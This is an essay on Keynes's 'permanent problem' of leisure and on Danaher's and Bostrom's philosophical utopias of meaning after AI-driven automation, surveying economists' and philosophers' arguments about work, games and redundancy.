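# Meaning and leisure after work: Keynes's permanent problem and the utopias of Danaher and Bostrom

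## Keynes's 1930 essay and the permanent problem

In 1930 the British economist John Maynard Keynes published a short essay, *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, about how people might live a century later. He expected growth to free the rich countries from the struggle for subsistence, which he called the economic problem. People would then face what he called the permanent problem of how to use that freedom, and fill the leisure that came with it, "to live wisely and agreeably and well". The philosophers John Danaher, in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), and Nick Bostrom, in *Deep Utopia* (2024), have since asked the same question about a world in which machines, including artificial intelligence, do the work.

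Work here means activity that someone does for pay or in the hope of pay. This narrow definition, which is Danaher's, excludes bringing up one's own child or learning Greek, however tiring. Meaning in life is whatever makes a life significant or worthwhile, as distinct from pleasant. Philosophers disagree about where it comes from. Some think it depends only on a person's own attitudes, so that caring deeply about something is enough. Others think the person must achieve something of real value, and others require both. Keynes did not use the term, and his phrase "wisely and agreeably and well" combines meaning with pleasantness. "Agreeably" describes a pleasant life, while "wisely" and "well" imply more than that.

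### The forecast

Keynes first gave the essay as a talk in 1928, mostly to student societies. He reworked it for a lecture in Madrid in June 1930, with the Great Depression under way, according to Pecchi and Piga in *Revisiting Keynes*, a 2008 collection of economists' replies to the essay. He argued that his contemporaries were mistaking growing pains for economic decline.

His case rested on compound growth. Before about 1700, he wrote, the average standard of life in civilised countries had never more than doubled between a bad period and a good one, because technology barely improved and capital failed to accumulate. Then technology began to improve and capital began to accumulate. To illustrate the effect of accumulation, he used the £40,000 that Elizabeth I had left from Francis Drake's plunder after paying her foreign debts, which she invested in the Levant Company. He calculated that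 at 3¼ per cent a year, this sum would have grown to about £4 billion by 1930, roughly equal to Britain's total foreign investment.

Keynes assumed that over the following century capital would grow by 2 per cent a year and technical efficiency by more than 1 per cent. He predicted that by 2030 the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be between four and eight times as high as in 1930, provided there were no important wars or rise in population. Compounded over a century, a fourfold rise needs income growth of only about 1.4 per cent a year, and an eightfold rise about 2.1 per cent.

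Keynes called the trouble of the moment "technological unemployment", meaning that people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought that farming, mining and manufacturing might soon need only a quarter of the effort they then took. But he saw this unemployment as a "temporary phase of maladjustment" and believed that, over a hundred years, mankind was solving its economic problem by saving labour in this way. The Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, points out that Keynes assumed the lost hours would be spread across everyone as shorter days, on wages high enough to live well, when they might instead leave some people with no job at all.

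To argue that riches would lead to leisure, Keynes distinguished two kinds of need. People feel absolute needs whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs only because satisfying them "lifts us above" other people. He conceded that relative needs may be insatiable, since they rise with the general level. But he thought absolute needs could be fully met, and that people would then prefer to spend their energy on "non-economic purposes". He did not estimate how much ordinary spending goes on each kind. If most of what people buy above subsistence serves relative needs, an eightfold rise in income brings them no nearer to choosing leisure over more income.

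### Why Keynes felt dread

Keynes wrote that nobody could look forward to the age of leisure "without a dread". Part of his reason was that evolution had fitted human instincts to the struggle for subsistence, and without it "mankind will be deprived of its traditional purpose". Within a few decades, people would have to shed habits bred over countless generations. He expected something like a general "nervous breakdown", and believed he had already seen it among the wives of well-to-do men in England and America, who no longer had to cook, clean and mend and could find nothing more amusing to do.

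He also quoted the epitaph that an old charwoman (a cleaner) was said to have written for herself. She tells her friends not to mourn, because "I'm going to do nothing for ever and ever". Her heaven is full of music, but others do the singing. Keynes thought life there would be tolerable only for those who sang, "and how few of us can sing!" He was worried about ability as well as idleness. Using free time well is a skill that most people have had little chance to learn, and he feared most for the ordinary person without special talents who had also lost the support of land, custom or tradition.

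Keynes drew his evidence from the rich, whom he called "our advance guard" because they already lived without needing to work. Most of them, he thought, had "failed disastrously". This was one well-connected man's impression, and studies of lottery winners, retirees and aristocrats now offer firmer evidence. He was also describing only people who had an independent income "but no associations or duties or ties", which leaves open whether they suffered from the lack of work or from the lack of ties.

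### Three hours a day and the art of life

Keynes thought the "old Adam" in people was so strong that for many ages everyone would need some work to be contented. As an immediate remedy for the loss of work, he proposed that people share the remaining jobs as widely as possible, in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, and do more for themselves than the rich of his day did. He claimed only that this might "put off the problem for a great while".

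In the longer run, Keynes expected morals to change. Once society no longer needed people to accumulate capital, it could stop praising them for it. The love of money as a possession, rather than as a means of enjoying life, would look like "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". People would honour those who take direct enjoyment in things, and would cultivate "the art of life itself". Keynes saw no harm in starting to experiment with that art at once, but he thought avarice would have to stay in place for at least another hundred years, because "foul is useful and fair is not".

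The habit he most wanted people to outgrow was "purposiveness", caring more about the remote results of an action than about its own quality or its effects close at hand. The purposive man does not love his cat but his cat's kittens, and in truth only the kittens' kittens. He never eats jam today. (The passage also contains an aside about Jews, immortality and compound interest. The economist Jörg Bibow (2024), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, a retrospective that borrows Keynes's title, calls it antisemitic, and it is.)

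Keynes's attack on purposiveness is funny but probably goes too far. Jean-Paul Fitoussi, a contributor to Pecchi and Piga's collection, could not see why seizing the day should be a better moral guide than concern for the future, which can amount to altruism towards later generations. If a meaningful life requires real achievement, it also requires some attention to the future. Few people would compile a dictionary, for example, just for the pleasure of writing each entry. Keynes did allow one exception, writing that it would remain reasonable to be economically purposive for others after it had stopped being reasonable for oneself.

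### Incomes and hours since 1930

Keynes was right about income. Crafts (2021) reports in *The 15-Hour Week* that Britain's real output per person in 2011 was a little over five times its 1931 level. That is growth of about 2.1 per cent a year, the top of Keynes's range, even though Britain grew more slowly than most of its peers. Friedman found that output per person in the United States was on course to rise eightfold by 2029, even after the financial crisis of 2007–9. Bibow, looking at the record to 2023, judged that the rich countries were on track to reach or exceed the forecast.

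Working hours, however, have fallen much less than Keynes predicted. British men worked about 2,500 hours a year in 1931 and 1,840 in 2011, whereas a fifteen-hour week would come to 780. The average American working week had dropped from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930, so Keynes was extending a real trend. It fell further, to just under 39 hours by 1970, but was still 38.5 in 2012, according to Friedman. According to Our World in Data's *Working hours in wealthy countries have been reduced by half*, workers in these countries worked between 1,300 and 1,800 hours in 2017, or 25 to 35 a week averaged over the whole year.

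Bibow argues that Keynes's phrases "for many ages to come" and "may put off the problem" do not amount to a forecast that everyone would work fifteen hours a week by 2030. That seems right as a reading of the text, but it does not vindicate Keynes's broader expectation that people several times richer would turn away from economic ends.

Crafts offers a more interesting defence of Keynes by counting free time over a lifetime. A 20-year-old British man could expect fewer than five years of retirement in 1931 and more than sixteen in 2011. Crafts calculates that total waking hours outside paid work rose by 58 per cent between the two dates. He then estimates what Keynes would have predicted on the same basis, using the life expectancy that experts forecast in the 1930s, a fifteen-hour week and retirement at 65, and gets 53 per cent. By this measure the free time did arrive, but about 69 per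 cent of the increase falls in retirement. Men also do more housework now, and when it is excluded, leisure rose by only about 42 per cent, against the 56.5 per cent that Crafts thinks Keynes would have expected. The figures cover men only, and Crafts admits that the housework estimate for 1931 is an educated guess. Even so, the need to save for a longer retirement may be one reason the working week stayed long.

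### Why people kept working

Critics often say that Keynes misjudged status. BI Norwegian Business School (2026) holds that he expected relative needs to diminish and that the opposite happened. This is a little unfair, because Keynes said such needs might be insatiable, though he then reasoned as if they would not matter much. Robert Frank makes a better version of the argument in *Revisiting Keynes*. He agrees that few people consciously want to outdo their neighbours, but argues that what counts as a good house or car depends on what is around it, so even someone without envy can keep wanting better ones. Friedman adds network effects. Nearly half of American households had a telephone in 1930, and today anyone without one is cut off from ordinary life. This need does not fit well into either of Keynes's two classes, because it is real but other people's purchases created it.

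None of this explains why the American working week stopped shrinking around 1970, since people compared themselves with their neighbours before then too. Friedman's main explanation, that the gains from growth were shared unequally, does fit the dates. Median family income in the United States grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973, but by only 0.3 per cent a year from then until 2012. The typical family never reached the income Keynes had predicted, and its hours stopped falling at about the time its income almost stopped growing. Robert Solow also called Keynes's lack of interest in distribution "a serious flaw".

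But the people who gained most did not cut their hours most, which they should have done if people work long hours because they missed out on the gains. Richard Freeman observes that in the United States the "workaholic rich" have replaced the idle rich, and that the better paid now work more hours than the worse paid. Crafts found a similar reversal in Britain, where the paid work of highly educated men rose from 320 to 332 minutes a day between 1974 and 2014, while that of the least educated men fell from 356 to 318.

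Freeman himself answers that many people like going to work. They meet friends there, and by his account 40 to 60 per cent of American workers have dated someone from the office. Edmund Phelps goes further, arguing that jobs give people problems to solve and talents to develop, a benefit he thinks Keynes never saw. Gary Becker and Luis Rayo reply to Keynes with price theory. A rise in wages makes people richer, so they can afford more leisure, but each hour off also costs them more in lost pay. Most high earners today give up wages when they rest, unlike the gentlemen Keynes watched, who lived on land and investments.

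Free choice and policy also seem to affect how much people work. Fabrizio Zilibotti notes that in the mid-1970s the British, French and Germans worked 5 to 10 per cent more than Americans, but by about 2000 they worked only 70 to 75 per cent as much. Economists dispute whether taxes or preferences caused the change. Either way, Europeans took a good part of their economic growth as time off, which makes it hard to believe that human nature fixes the working week at forty hours.

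Friedman probably best explains why American working hours stopped falling when they did, while Freeman, along with Becker and Rayo, probably best explains who works longest. If Friedman is right, most families have not yet reached the abundance that was supposed to create the permanent problem. On Freeman's and Phelps's accounts, a job gives people something that a larger income would not replace.

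### Has the problem already arrived?

Brink Lindsey, of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think-tank, believes that rich societies already face Keynes's question and are handling it badly. In *The Permanent Problem* (2026) he argues that they have reached mass plenty without mass flourishing. He told Geoff Kabaservice (Kabaservice and Lindsey (2026), in *From material abundance to mass flourishing, with Brink Lindsey*) that once absolute poverty became the exception, people raised their expectations. They now want purpose, status and belonging, which the present economy supplies fairly well only to the 20 or 30 per cent in the educated professional and managerial class. Lindsey describes a "triple crisis" of inclusion, as class divisions harden and social ties fray; of dynamism, as growth slows; and of politics, which fails to repair the other two. He thinks Keynes's phrase "nervous breakdown"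 describes the result well. His remedies include faster technical progress in housing and energy, and local communities that use new technology to do more for themselves. But he does not share Keynes's ideal of living like the lilies of the field, without toil, and wants a society with large projects still under way.

In *Let’s Not Grant the Postliberal Critique of Market Liberalism*, published in The UnPopulist, Jonathan Rauch of the Brookings Institution objects that he has read the book's argument before. In 1970 the sociologist Philip Slater asked why Americans were so prosperous and so unhappy, and called for a new culture. A decade of national gloom followed and then lifted, and Rauch concludes that bad policy and bad leadership had been more to blame than the American soul. He does not accept that society is falling apart, and adds that if it were, a scattering of intentional communities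 could hardly save it. He also writes that the book's first seven chapters could pass for a "postliberal screed", the work of someone who thinks liberal modernity was a mistake from the start.

Most of the reply addressed that last remark. In *Links and some thoughts about early critics*, Lindsey quoted his own book to show that he considers capitalism the greatest engine of progress ever devised and thinks that by historical standards "things have never been better", but he wants to judge the present by a stricter standard than the past. The economist Brad DeLong defended him in *Assessing Brink Lindsey's "the Permanent Problem"*, arguing that Lindsey wants to use capitalism's surplus to rebuild families, communities and associations, not to overthrow capitalism. DeLong deferred his own judgment of the diagnosis. Both answers rebut the label, but neither does much to show that today's malaise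 will outlast that of the 1970s. By August 2026 Lindsey and Rauch had moved closer. Talking with Lindsey in *Responding to the crisis of liberalism, Jonathan Rauch* (2026), Rauch still placed the trouble mainly in politics, but he granted that flourishing seemed to be "where a core locus of problems lies".

Another reason to be careful with Lindsey's evidence is that it may tell us little about leisure. Keynes feared for people with nothing they had to do, whereas the people Lindsey worries about mostly have jobs or need them, and one of their complaints is that those jobs no longer earn much respect. This is a problem of status among workers in a rich society. It fits a suggestion that DeLong, in *The Permanent Problem of the Human Race*, takes from the journalist Matthew Yglesias, that people need a valued social identity, which can come from a job or from being retired.

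### What full automation changes

Lindsey has since connected his theme to AI in "Superhuman AI would bring the permanent problem front and center", a February 2026 essay in his newsletter, *The Permanent Problem*. Full automation would invalidate Keynes's assumption about wages. Solow considered the extreme case in which robots do almost all production. Wages' share of income falls close to zero, and workers can live only if they own capital. James Meade, writing in 1965, imagined most people reduced to serving the machines' owners as butlers and kitchen maids.

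Suppose a society avoids that and gives everyone a good income from the machines. Its members would then be like Keynes's gentlemen, with money coming in and no wages to lose by resting, and Becker and Rayo's reason for long hours would disappear. Keynes's remedy would disappear too, because it relied on each person having about three hours of needed work a day and the option of helping others who were still poor. Danaher describes a future without jobs and argues that most people would be better off in it. Bostrom goes further, to what he calls deep redundancy, in which people lose the practical reasons for doing almost anything themselves, even for their own fitness or learning. People would no longer have a three-hour shift to satisfy the old Adam's need for work, and would have to find reasons for acting that did not depend on anyone needing the result.

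## Danaher's Automation and Utopia: leaving work for games

Danaher's *Automation and Utopia* (2019) defends four propositions. The first is that machines can take over work and that people should welcome this, because work is bad for most people most of the time. The second is that automation outside work threatens well-being and meaning. The third is that people could respond by building a cyborg utopia, merging with machines to stay useful, though he doubts that this would be practical or very utopian. The fourth is that they would do better to build a virtual utopia, in which machines do whatever needs doing and people withdraw into game-like activities that they pursue for their own sake. He uses "utopia" to mean an achievable society that is radically better than the present one but not necessarily perfect. Unlike Keynes, who wanted to share work out at fifteen hours a week, Danaher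 would prefer that nobody had to work.

Danaher, a law lecturer at Galway when the book came out, made the case again that year in a chapter, *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019). He argues against work in much the same way in both, but defends games on partly different grounds.

### Why work is bad even for people who enjoy it

Danaher accepts that many people like their jobs, and he finds the fault in the system of employment. Critics who argue that work makes people miserable, as many do, have to explain away these happy workers. Danaher describes a collective action problem: taking a job makes sense for each person, but when everyone does so, the resulting pattern of employment is bad for the majority. Employers dominate their workers, jobs become fragmented and insecure, and rewards grow more unequal. Work also takes over people's time, including the hours they spend proving that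 they are employable. Technology makes all this worse, for example by letting employers watch staff more closely and reach them at any hour. According to Synapse Analytics' *Automation of Labor*, a reader's review, the book also says that most people are unhappy with their jobs. This complaint is weaker than the others because it depends on how workers feel.

Danaher thinks improving jobs would be harder than abandoning them. In a review of *Automation and Utopia*, Pitts reports Danaher's argument that reform would require changing the basic rules of capitalism, suppressing some widely used technologies and rewriting legal and social norms. Pitts calls this argument short-sighted because it overlooks what organised labour might win. Danaher's own plan also needs a large reform, a basic income or something like it, so that people without jobs do not starve. If that income were generous, workers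 could afford to leave bad jobs, and much of the domination Danaher describes depends on their being unable to.

The case for ending work therefore rests mainly on what Danaher calls the opportunity cost thesis, that a life without work would be better than a life with even fairly good work. He concedes that anyone who rejects the thesis could reasonably try to slow automation and reform work. Bertrand Russell defended it by crediting the leisure classes with the advances of civilisation. Danaher finds this argument elitist and objects that Russell still judges a life by its output. He argues more simply that people who had a secure income without needing to work would be free to do what they most want.

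### What automation takes away outside work

This freedom is worth less if machines also do the things people most want to do. Danaher thinks it naive to expect automation to stop at unpleasant jobs. Machines able to end work would probably also make scientific discoveries and relieve suffering, or help so much that the human contribution hardly mattered. He calls this a paradox, since the automation that frees people from work may undermine what they hoped to do with their freedom.

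The threat is serious because Danaher thinks a meaningful life requires people both to find their activities fulfilling and to make some positive difference to the world, most obviously through the good, the true or the beautiful (quoted in Cea, Lueje Seeger and Wachter, 2023, *Technological Unemployment and Meaning in Life*). Someone who watches a machine cure a disease may be delighted, but has not made that difference. Danaher thought art was less exposed to this threat than science or moral work.

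Danaher and the philosopher Sven Nyholm later called the loss that workers suffer when automation reduces their chances of a meaningful achievement an "achievement gap". Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, distinguishes two claims. The weak claim is that automation may open such gaps, and the strong claim is that it may leave people with fewer chances of achievement on balance. The weak claim could be true even if new achievements appeared elsewhere. Danaher's paradox depends on the strong claim being true outside the workplace as well as in it.

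Danaher lists five threats from automating technologies. They block human achievement. They make the world more opaque, which encourages a kind of superstition about technology. They monopolise attention, and they manipulate and dominate people. They also turn people into moral patients, passive recipients of benefits who no longer bring about change themselves. Opacity, distraction and manipulation already trouble people who have jobs, and a retreat into simulated worlds could make all three worse. Pitts complains that the book does not thoroughly discuss how to stop the owners of such worlds from exploiting the people inside.

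### Why Danaher turned away from cyborgs

Danaher's first answer was to integrate people with technology so that they could keep up with machines. In *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2016), published online that March and in print in 2017, he argued that enhanced humans could go on making discoveries and helping others. But by November 2016, in a talk he posted on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), he was arguing that the most plausible utopias give first place to the "ludic", or game-playing, life.

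Danaher discusses the cyborg utopia at length and grants that it has real attractions, including longer lives and an ever-expanding horizon to strive for. He ranks it lower for two main reasons. First, its appeal lies in preserving the present sources of meaning, so if it succeeded it might make people employable again and pull them back into work. Second, it depends on technologies that may arrive too late or never. Pitts reports that Danaher also worries that cyborgs would depend even more on machines and that the change would disrupt humanist values.

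Neither of Danaher's main reasons shows that an enhanced scientist would lead a less meaningful life than an unenhanced chess player. On his own theory, the scientist has more of what meaning requires. His ranking depends on feasibility and on his claim that work is bad, so a reader who doubts that claim has much less reason to prefer games.

The philosopher Michael Hauskeller thought people needed no such remedy. His reply to the article on integration (Hauskeller 2017), which also appears as Daily Philosophy's *Should We Fear Technological Unemployment?*, argues that unemployment hurts because it brings poverty, low status and empty hours that people have not learned to fill. If everyone stopped working and had a good income, the poverty and stigma would disappear, and people could learn to use the hours, as most retired people do. He saw no evidence that the leisure class finds life less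 meaningful than workers do. Keynes had looked at the same class and decided that most of it had failed disastrously, but neither man offered data.

Hauskeller also argued that people can find meaning as observers. They already find it in books they did not write and in a sea they did not create, so they could find it in the achievements of machines. Danaher could accept that this would be rewarding, but on his theory, meaning requires a contribution, which a reader or a swimmer does not make. The two therefore disagree more about what meaning is than about the future. Danaher does not appear to have replied.

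### What counts as a game

Danaher's alternative to cyborgs drew on *The Grasshopper* (1978), a philosophical dialogue by Bernard Suits. Suits imagined a world where machines satisfy every material want, and argued that people there would have nothing left to do but play games. He thought this was the ideal of human existence.

According to Suits, a game has a goal that can be described without mentioning the game (the prelusory goal), rules that forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it (the constitutive rules), and players who accept those rules willingly (the lusory attitude). In golf, the goal is to get a ball into a hole. A player could carry the ball over and drop it in, but the rules require hitting it with a club from a long way off. Golfers accept this inefficient method because without it there would be no golf. A prisoner whose guards forced him to hit balls into holes under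 the same rules would not be playing, because he did not accept the rules willingly.

Danaher adds that a game must be trivial, meaning that it serves no higher purpose and the players know it. A round of golf feeds nobody and adds nothing to human knowledge, though it may make the golfer happier or more patient, and the friendships and frustrations are real. On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), he writes that people in a world of games play "purely for the hell of it". A touring professional's golf is harder to classify, because their living depends on the score. Danaher says that machines have made blacksmiths' skill unnecessary, and that only the pay stops their craft from being a game. The same presumably applies to professional golfers.

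The condition also counters the historian Yuval Noah Harari's claim that religion and consumerism are already virtual-reality games. Believers do not think salvation is trivial. A pointless office job is not a game either, because losing it can leave a person destitute.

### Craft, action and idleness

Danaher's main argument for the game-like life is about craft, the patient mastery of a skill. It runs as follows:

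1. A life of craft is a flourishing life.
2. Economic and other instrumental pressures distort that life.
3. A game-like world lacks those pressures and still gives people somewhere to practise a craft.
4. So a life of craft does best in a game-like world.

For the first premise, Danaher points to master chess players and furniture-makers, who become absorbed in what they do and find it very satisfying. He also borrows the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's idea that virtues make sense only within particular activities. A person is courageous as a soldier or a footballer, for example, rather than in general. Almost any serious activity could therefore support a good life, though torture could not, even if the torturer were honest. For the second premise, Danaher cites the sociologist Richard Sennett, who argues that the profit motive pushes craftspeople into mediocre mass production, while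 communist planning often replaced skill with incompetence. The third premise follows largely from the definition of a game, and Danaher adds that many old crafts are already nearly games.

The second premise is the weak one, because Sennett's examples show that bosses and planners can spoil a craft, but not that usefulness does. A carpenter who makes a chair for a friend is unpaid, but the chair still has to bear the friend's weight, which is part of what makes the work exacting. The argument therefore supports unpaid craft, which could be useful as well as skilled. To defend trivial craft, Danaher has to rely on his forecast that machines will make everything useful better than people can.

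His second argument draws on the political theorist Hannah Arendt. She ranked three kinds of activity: labour, which keeps bodies alive; work, which builds a lasting human world; and action, which starts something new among other people. She thought modern life was reducing everything to labour. Danaher argues that games would restore the higher kinds, since players invent new moves and new games before an audience of their peers. He adds that people would have more time for politics, like the leisured classes of Greece and Rome. But politics has serious consequences, so by his own definition it is not a game. He says he does not rely heavily on this argument.

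In his third argument, Danaher defends idleness, following the philosopher Brian O'Connor. Kant held that people have a duty not to waste their talents. O'Connor replies that people who need not please employers or customers can live more authentically and are harder to manipulate. Danaher also cites basic income trials in which recipients did not become idle, though none tested a world without jobs. The argument makes a good case for free time but gives no particular reason to fill it with games. It also favours a less disciplined life than the craft argument, which involves years of practice, although people could choose either.

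### Nozick and the many virtual worlds

Danaher's book takes a second argument for the virtual utopia from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which the chapter does not mention. Nozick thought that people differ too much for any one society to suit them all, so the best arrangement would be a "meta-utopia" in which they could choose among many. This is hard to achieve on a single planet, because imperialist communities threaten the others and nobody can divide the land fairly. According to Synapse Analytics, Danaher's solution is to move the communities into virtual worlds. Every group could then have the climate it liked, and imperialists could expand for ever without touching anyone else, though this would satisfy only those who were content with simulated subjects.

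Danaher uses "virtual" differently in the two arguments. He says that the virtual utopia depends on no particular technology and that game-like places in the physical world count too, so a chess club would qualify. But Nozick's many worlds need computers. Cea and colleagues object that the looser version is hardly distinct from plain leisure, and advise Danaher to commit to computer simulation. They also criticise the simulated version, drawing on *buen vivir* ("good living"), a philosophy with roots in Latin American indigenous cultures that ties a good life to community and nature. They argue that simulated worlds would add to environmental damage, make relationships depend needlessly on technology and cut people off further from nature.

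These criticisms apply much less to chess clubs and mountain climbing. Danaher can escape them by keeping the looser definition, though he would then lose the Nozick argument. That seems reasonable, since the case for games does not depend on simulation and can be right without being novel. His later handbook chapter, *Virtual Reality and the Meaning of Life*, offers four arguments that virtual life can be meaningful, but he does not seem to have answered Cea and colleagues directly.

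### Are games a poorer good?

Many readers will feel that playing games while machines cure diseases is a lesser existence. Tasioulas (2024) offers a reason for this in *Work and Play in the Shadow of AI*, where he suggests that the core value of work is achievement, the use of human powers to meet a difficult challenge "for a worthwhile end". O'Brien (2025) likewise argues in *All Play and No Work?* that losing research and art to machines would be harder to remedy than losing tasks that people value only for their results.

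Danaher has three replies. He says that human goods are too varied to rank neatly, and that a world in which people are free to do nothing but play must already have abolished want and suffering. The absence of want and suffering is a good reason to want to live in such a world, but its inhabitants might still have less worth doing than people have now. He also argues that people may have a duty to withdraw, just as they would have a duty to stop driving if self-driving cars were much safer. This may well be true, but having a duty to withdraw would not reduce what people lose by doing so. Lastly, he insists that players' skills and virtues are real, which his critics can accept.

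Knell and Rüther (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work*, base the objection on Danaher's own theory. They accept that automation would create an achievement gap. But Danaher stipulates that games contribute nothing of great value to the good, the true or the beautiful, so they argue that moving into games would not narrow the gap. Games may make people flourish, they argue, but flourishing is not the same as meaning. They imagine a Sisyphus whose rock will stay at the top after rolling down a million times. He has an achievable goal and an artificial obstacle, as in a game, but they doubt that this makes his life meaningful.

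The example does not fully meet Suits's definition of a game, because the gods condemned Sisyphus to his task and he never chose the rules. Someone who chose the same task would be more like a mountaineer, and many people think mountaineering can add meaning to a life. But the main objection still holds, and it leaves Danaher with a dilemma. He draws on the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who finds value in achieving a goal by complex and difficult means. If difficulty is enough for meaning, a mathematician who proves a theorem unaided loses little even when a machine proved it years earlier, and automation was never much of a threat to achievement. If meaning also needs a valuable result, games cannot replace what automation takes away.

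Danaher partly accepts the second option in the book. He says that people must "make our peace with the severance problem" (quoted in Knell and Rüther), his name for the broken link between human effort and valuable results, and he offers agency, courage and creativity in exchange. This position is coherent, but it makes the virtual utopia more a good compromise than a full solution to the problem. He does not appear to have replied to Knell and Rüther.

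Knell and Rüther's own alternative also has gaps. They would share out part-time jobs in care and teaching, which they think machines without feelings cannot do adequately, and would count understanding art and science as a source of meaning, much as Hauskeller does. Sharing out jobs returns to Keynes's shared shifts, and the jobs would disappear if machines learned to care and teach well enough. They also admit that people with little gift for caring and little interest in art would have less meaningful lives.

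### Company and status

Danaher opens his chapter with the hikikomori, roughly half a million young people in Japan who have shut themselves away at home. This invites the objection that withdrawal breeds isolation and selfishness. He answers that he is not recommending their way of life. His game-like world leaves plenty of time for family and friends, and he says work keeps people from both. He adds that refusing to work looks selfish only while others need the labour. His reply about selfishness is convincing, but his reply about isolation shows only that people could spend their time with others, and many now meet their friends at work.

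Another worry is that players would chase fame, which could corrupt games as money corrupts crafts. Danaher replies that removing economic pressure would still be an improvement, and that the desire for status should weaken once security no longer depends on it. He also points to amateur leagues, whose members turn up every week for love of the game. But most of these amateurs have a job or another source of status, so losing a game does them little harm. They are poor evidence of how people would behave if games were the main way left to earn respect.

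Carlo Ludovico Cordasco and Carissa Véliz are more hopeful. In *Self-Esteem and Technological Unemployment* (2025), they argue that a policy of artificially preserving people's roles would not protect their self-esteem, because they would know they owed their roles to the policy. They suggest a life of play as one substitute and pursuing excellence in collaboration with machines as another. Games also have artificial obstacles, but the players know this from the start and nobody pretends the result is needed.

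### People who have built their lives around work

Danaher argues that people can find excellence, community and status in hobbies and voluntary activity, so they can lose their jobs without losing meaning. Lucas Scripter, who had replied to Danaher in *Meaningful lives in an age of artificial intelligence* (2022), raises a different difficulty in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (2026), which he calls the accessibility problem. A good activity may exist without being open to a particular person, because people build commitments and identities over many years. If self-driving lorries arrive suddenly, a driver who has built his life around his work loses part of who he is. Music may be a fine pursuit, but he may have neither the training for it nor any wish to acquire it. The problem is worse when a whole occupation disappears quickly, and worse still while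 other people have jobs and look down on those who do not.

Scripter grants that people can form new projects, so the argument does not prove that every such loss is permanent. He also accepts that later generations who have never known work may have nothing to mourn. The argument therefore applies to the years of transition and gives little reason to reject Danaher's utopia once it is complete.

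It does weaken his claim that games are the practical option. Danaher responds to the charge that his plan would need a cultural revolution by saying it would take only a "cultural reprioritisation", because play has a long history and automation may force the change anyway. That could be right for children who grow up expecting no job. But a fifty-year-old driver would have to replace one identity with another, perhaps within a few years, and a basic income would pay his bills without giving him anything he cared about doing. Danaher does not seem to have answered Scripter on this.

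## Bostrom's Deep Utopia: purpose when no effort is needed

A driver who loses his job to a machine can still get fit, learn Italian or bring up his children. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a world in which he would have no practical reason to do even these things. In this world, people have built superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of the wealth it brings. Machines do everything useful, and human nature is malleable. Bostrom calls this a solved world and asks what anyone would do there all day.

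Bostrom does not predict that things will go this well. In *The path to utopia*, a podcast interview (Greenberg, 2024), he explains that he sets aside the problems of getting AI to do what people want, stopping people from misusing it, and treating digital minds decently. Not everyone in a solved world would be satisfied, because two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world cannot both have it. But neither could get closer to it by taking a job, because almost nobody would pay a human for work that machines could do better and more cheaply.

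In a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Hammerton (2024) reports two reasons for studying so remote a case. Civilisation may soon have to choose what kind of future it wants, and people will choose better if they have thought about it beforehand. The case also works as a "philosophical particle accelerator", in which extreme conditions separate values that normally come together. A doctor today gets interest, respect and the satisfaction of curing people from the same job, so it is hard to tell how much each matters to her. Hammerton complains that Bostrom never returns to these reasons. The second is better because it holds even if a solved world never arrives.

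The book consists mostly of a week of lectures by a fictional older Bostrom, with interruptions from students and a fable about a fox. A dean cuts off the last lecture before the lecturer can reveal the meaning of life. The economist Robin Hanson, in his Overcoming Bias post *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, writes that Bostrom mostly tries to list as many sensible possibilities as he can. Bostrom told Greenberg that he was not trying to sell a particular vision.

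### From lost jobs to lost reasons

*Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, a reader's review by Smith, describes five kinds of utopia, which Bostrom orders by how much they change. The first has better government and culture, for example along feminist or Marxist lines. In a post-scarcity utopia, resources are abundant, but people still have to work to use them. In a post-work utopia, people no longer have to work, though some may continue for status. A post-instrumental utopia removes the need for any practical effort, even brushing one's teeth. In a plastic utopia, people can also reshape themselves, including their moods and desires. Danaher's utopia lies somewhere between post-work and post-instrumental.

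Bostrom calls the loss of jobs shallow redundancy, and the loss of practical reasons to do almost anything oneself deep redundancy. For example, a woman without a job still has a reason to run, because nobody else can get fit for her. But in a post-instrumental world, Hammerton explains, tiny robots could condition her body while she slept. Similarly, anyone who wants to read Dante in Italian must now study the language, employed or not, but machines might one day put the knowledge directly into the brain. Bostrom includes a five-page handout on whether this is possible.

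Bostrom also applies the argument to parenting. According to Ginevra Davis's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* in Arena Magazine, he suggests that if an AI nanny would raise a child better, parents who insisted on doing it themselves would always be causing some harm. Parents would then have a reason to stop, as well as losing a reason to continue.

Bostrom argues that many activities people think they value for their own sake have a large practical component, and lose much of their appeal without it. This seems right about exercise. A runner who likes the wind in her face could still run, but plenty of gym members would presumably take a pill instead. The claim is less obviously right about learning, because many people enjoy coming to understand something and would not want to skip the process.

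Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together. Having to pay the rent and look after one's teeth gives a life its shape, and he wonders whether people without such needs would become "contented pleasure blobs".

### Educating people for leisure

Bostrom's remedy for shallow redundancy is fairly conventional. He wants society to develop a leisure culture that educates people to live well without jobs. According to Hammerton, it would encourage hobbies and spirituality and teach people to appreciate the arts, sport, nature, food and conversation. Bostrom supports the idea with historical examples. A leisure culture is also a practical answer to Keynes's worry that few people can sing, since schools that now prepare children for employment could teach them to sing instead.

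Bostrom does not think the standard is very high. Smith quotes him as saying that even a life of brawling, overeating and sleeping late could be much better than drudgery under a nasty boss. In a 2026 interview with Levy, *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’*, he compared giving up half one's waking hours to a job one neither enjoys nor believes in to "a partial form of slavery".

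Education for leisure would come too late for the fifty-year-old driver. It also does little about deep redundancy. A leisure culture encourages people to practise and improve, but in a post-instrumental world they could improve without practising. They would keep up its activities only to the extent that they wanted to do them anyway.

### Five answers to deep redundancy

Bostrom offers layered answers to deep redundancy. In *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reads them as solutions for people with increasingly strict views about what counts as cheating.

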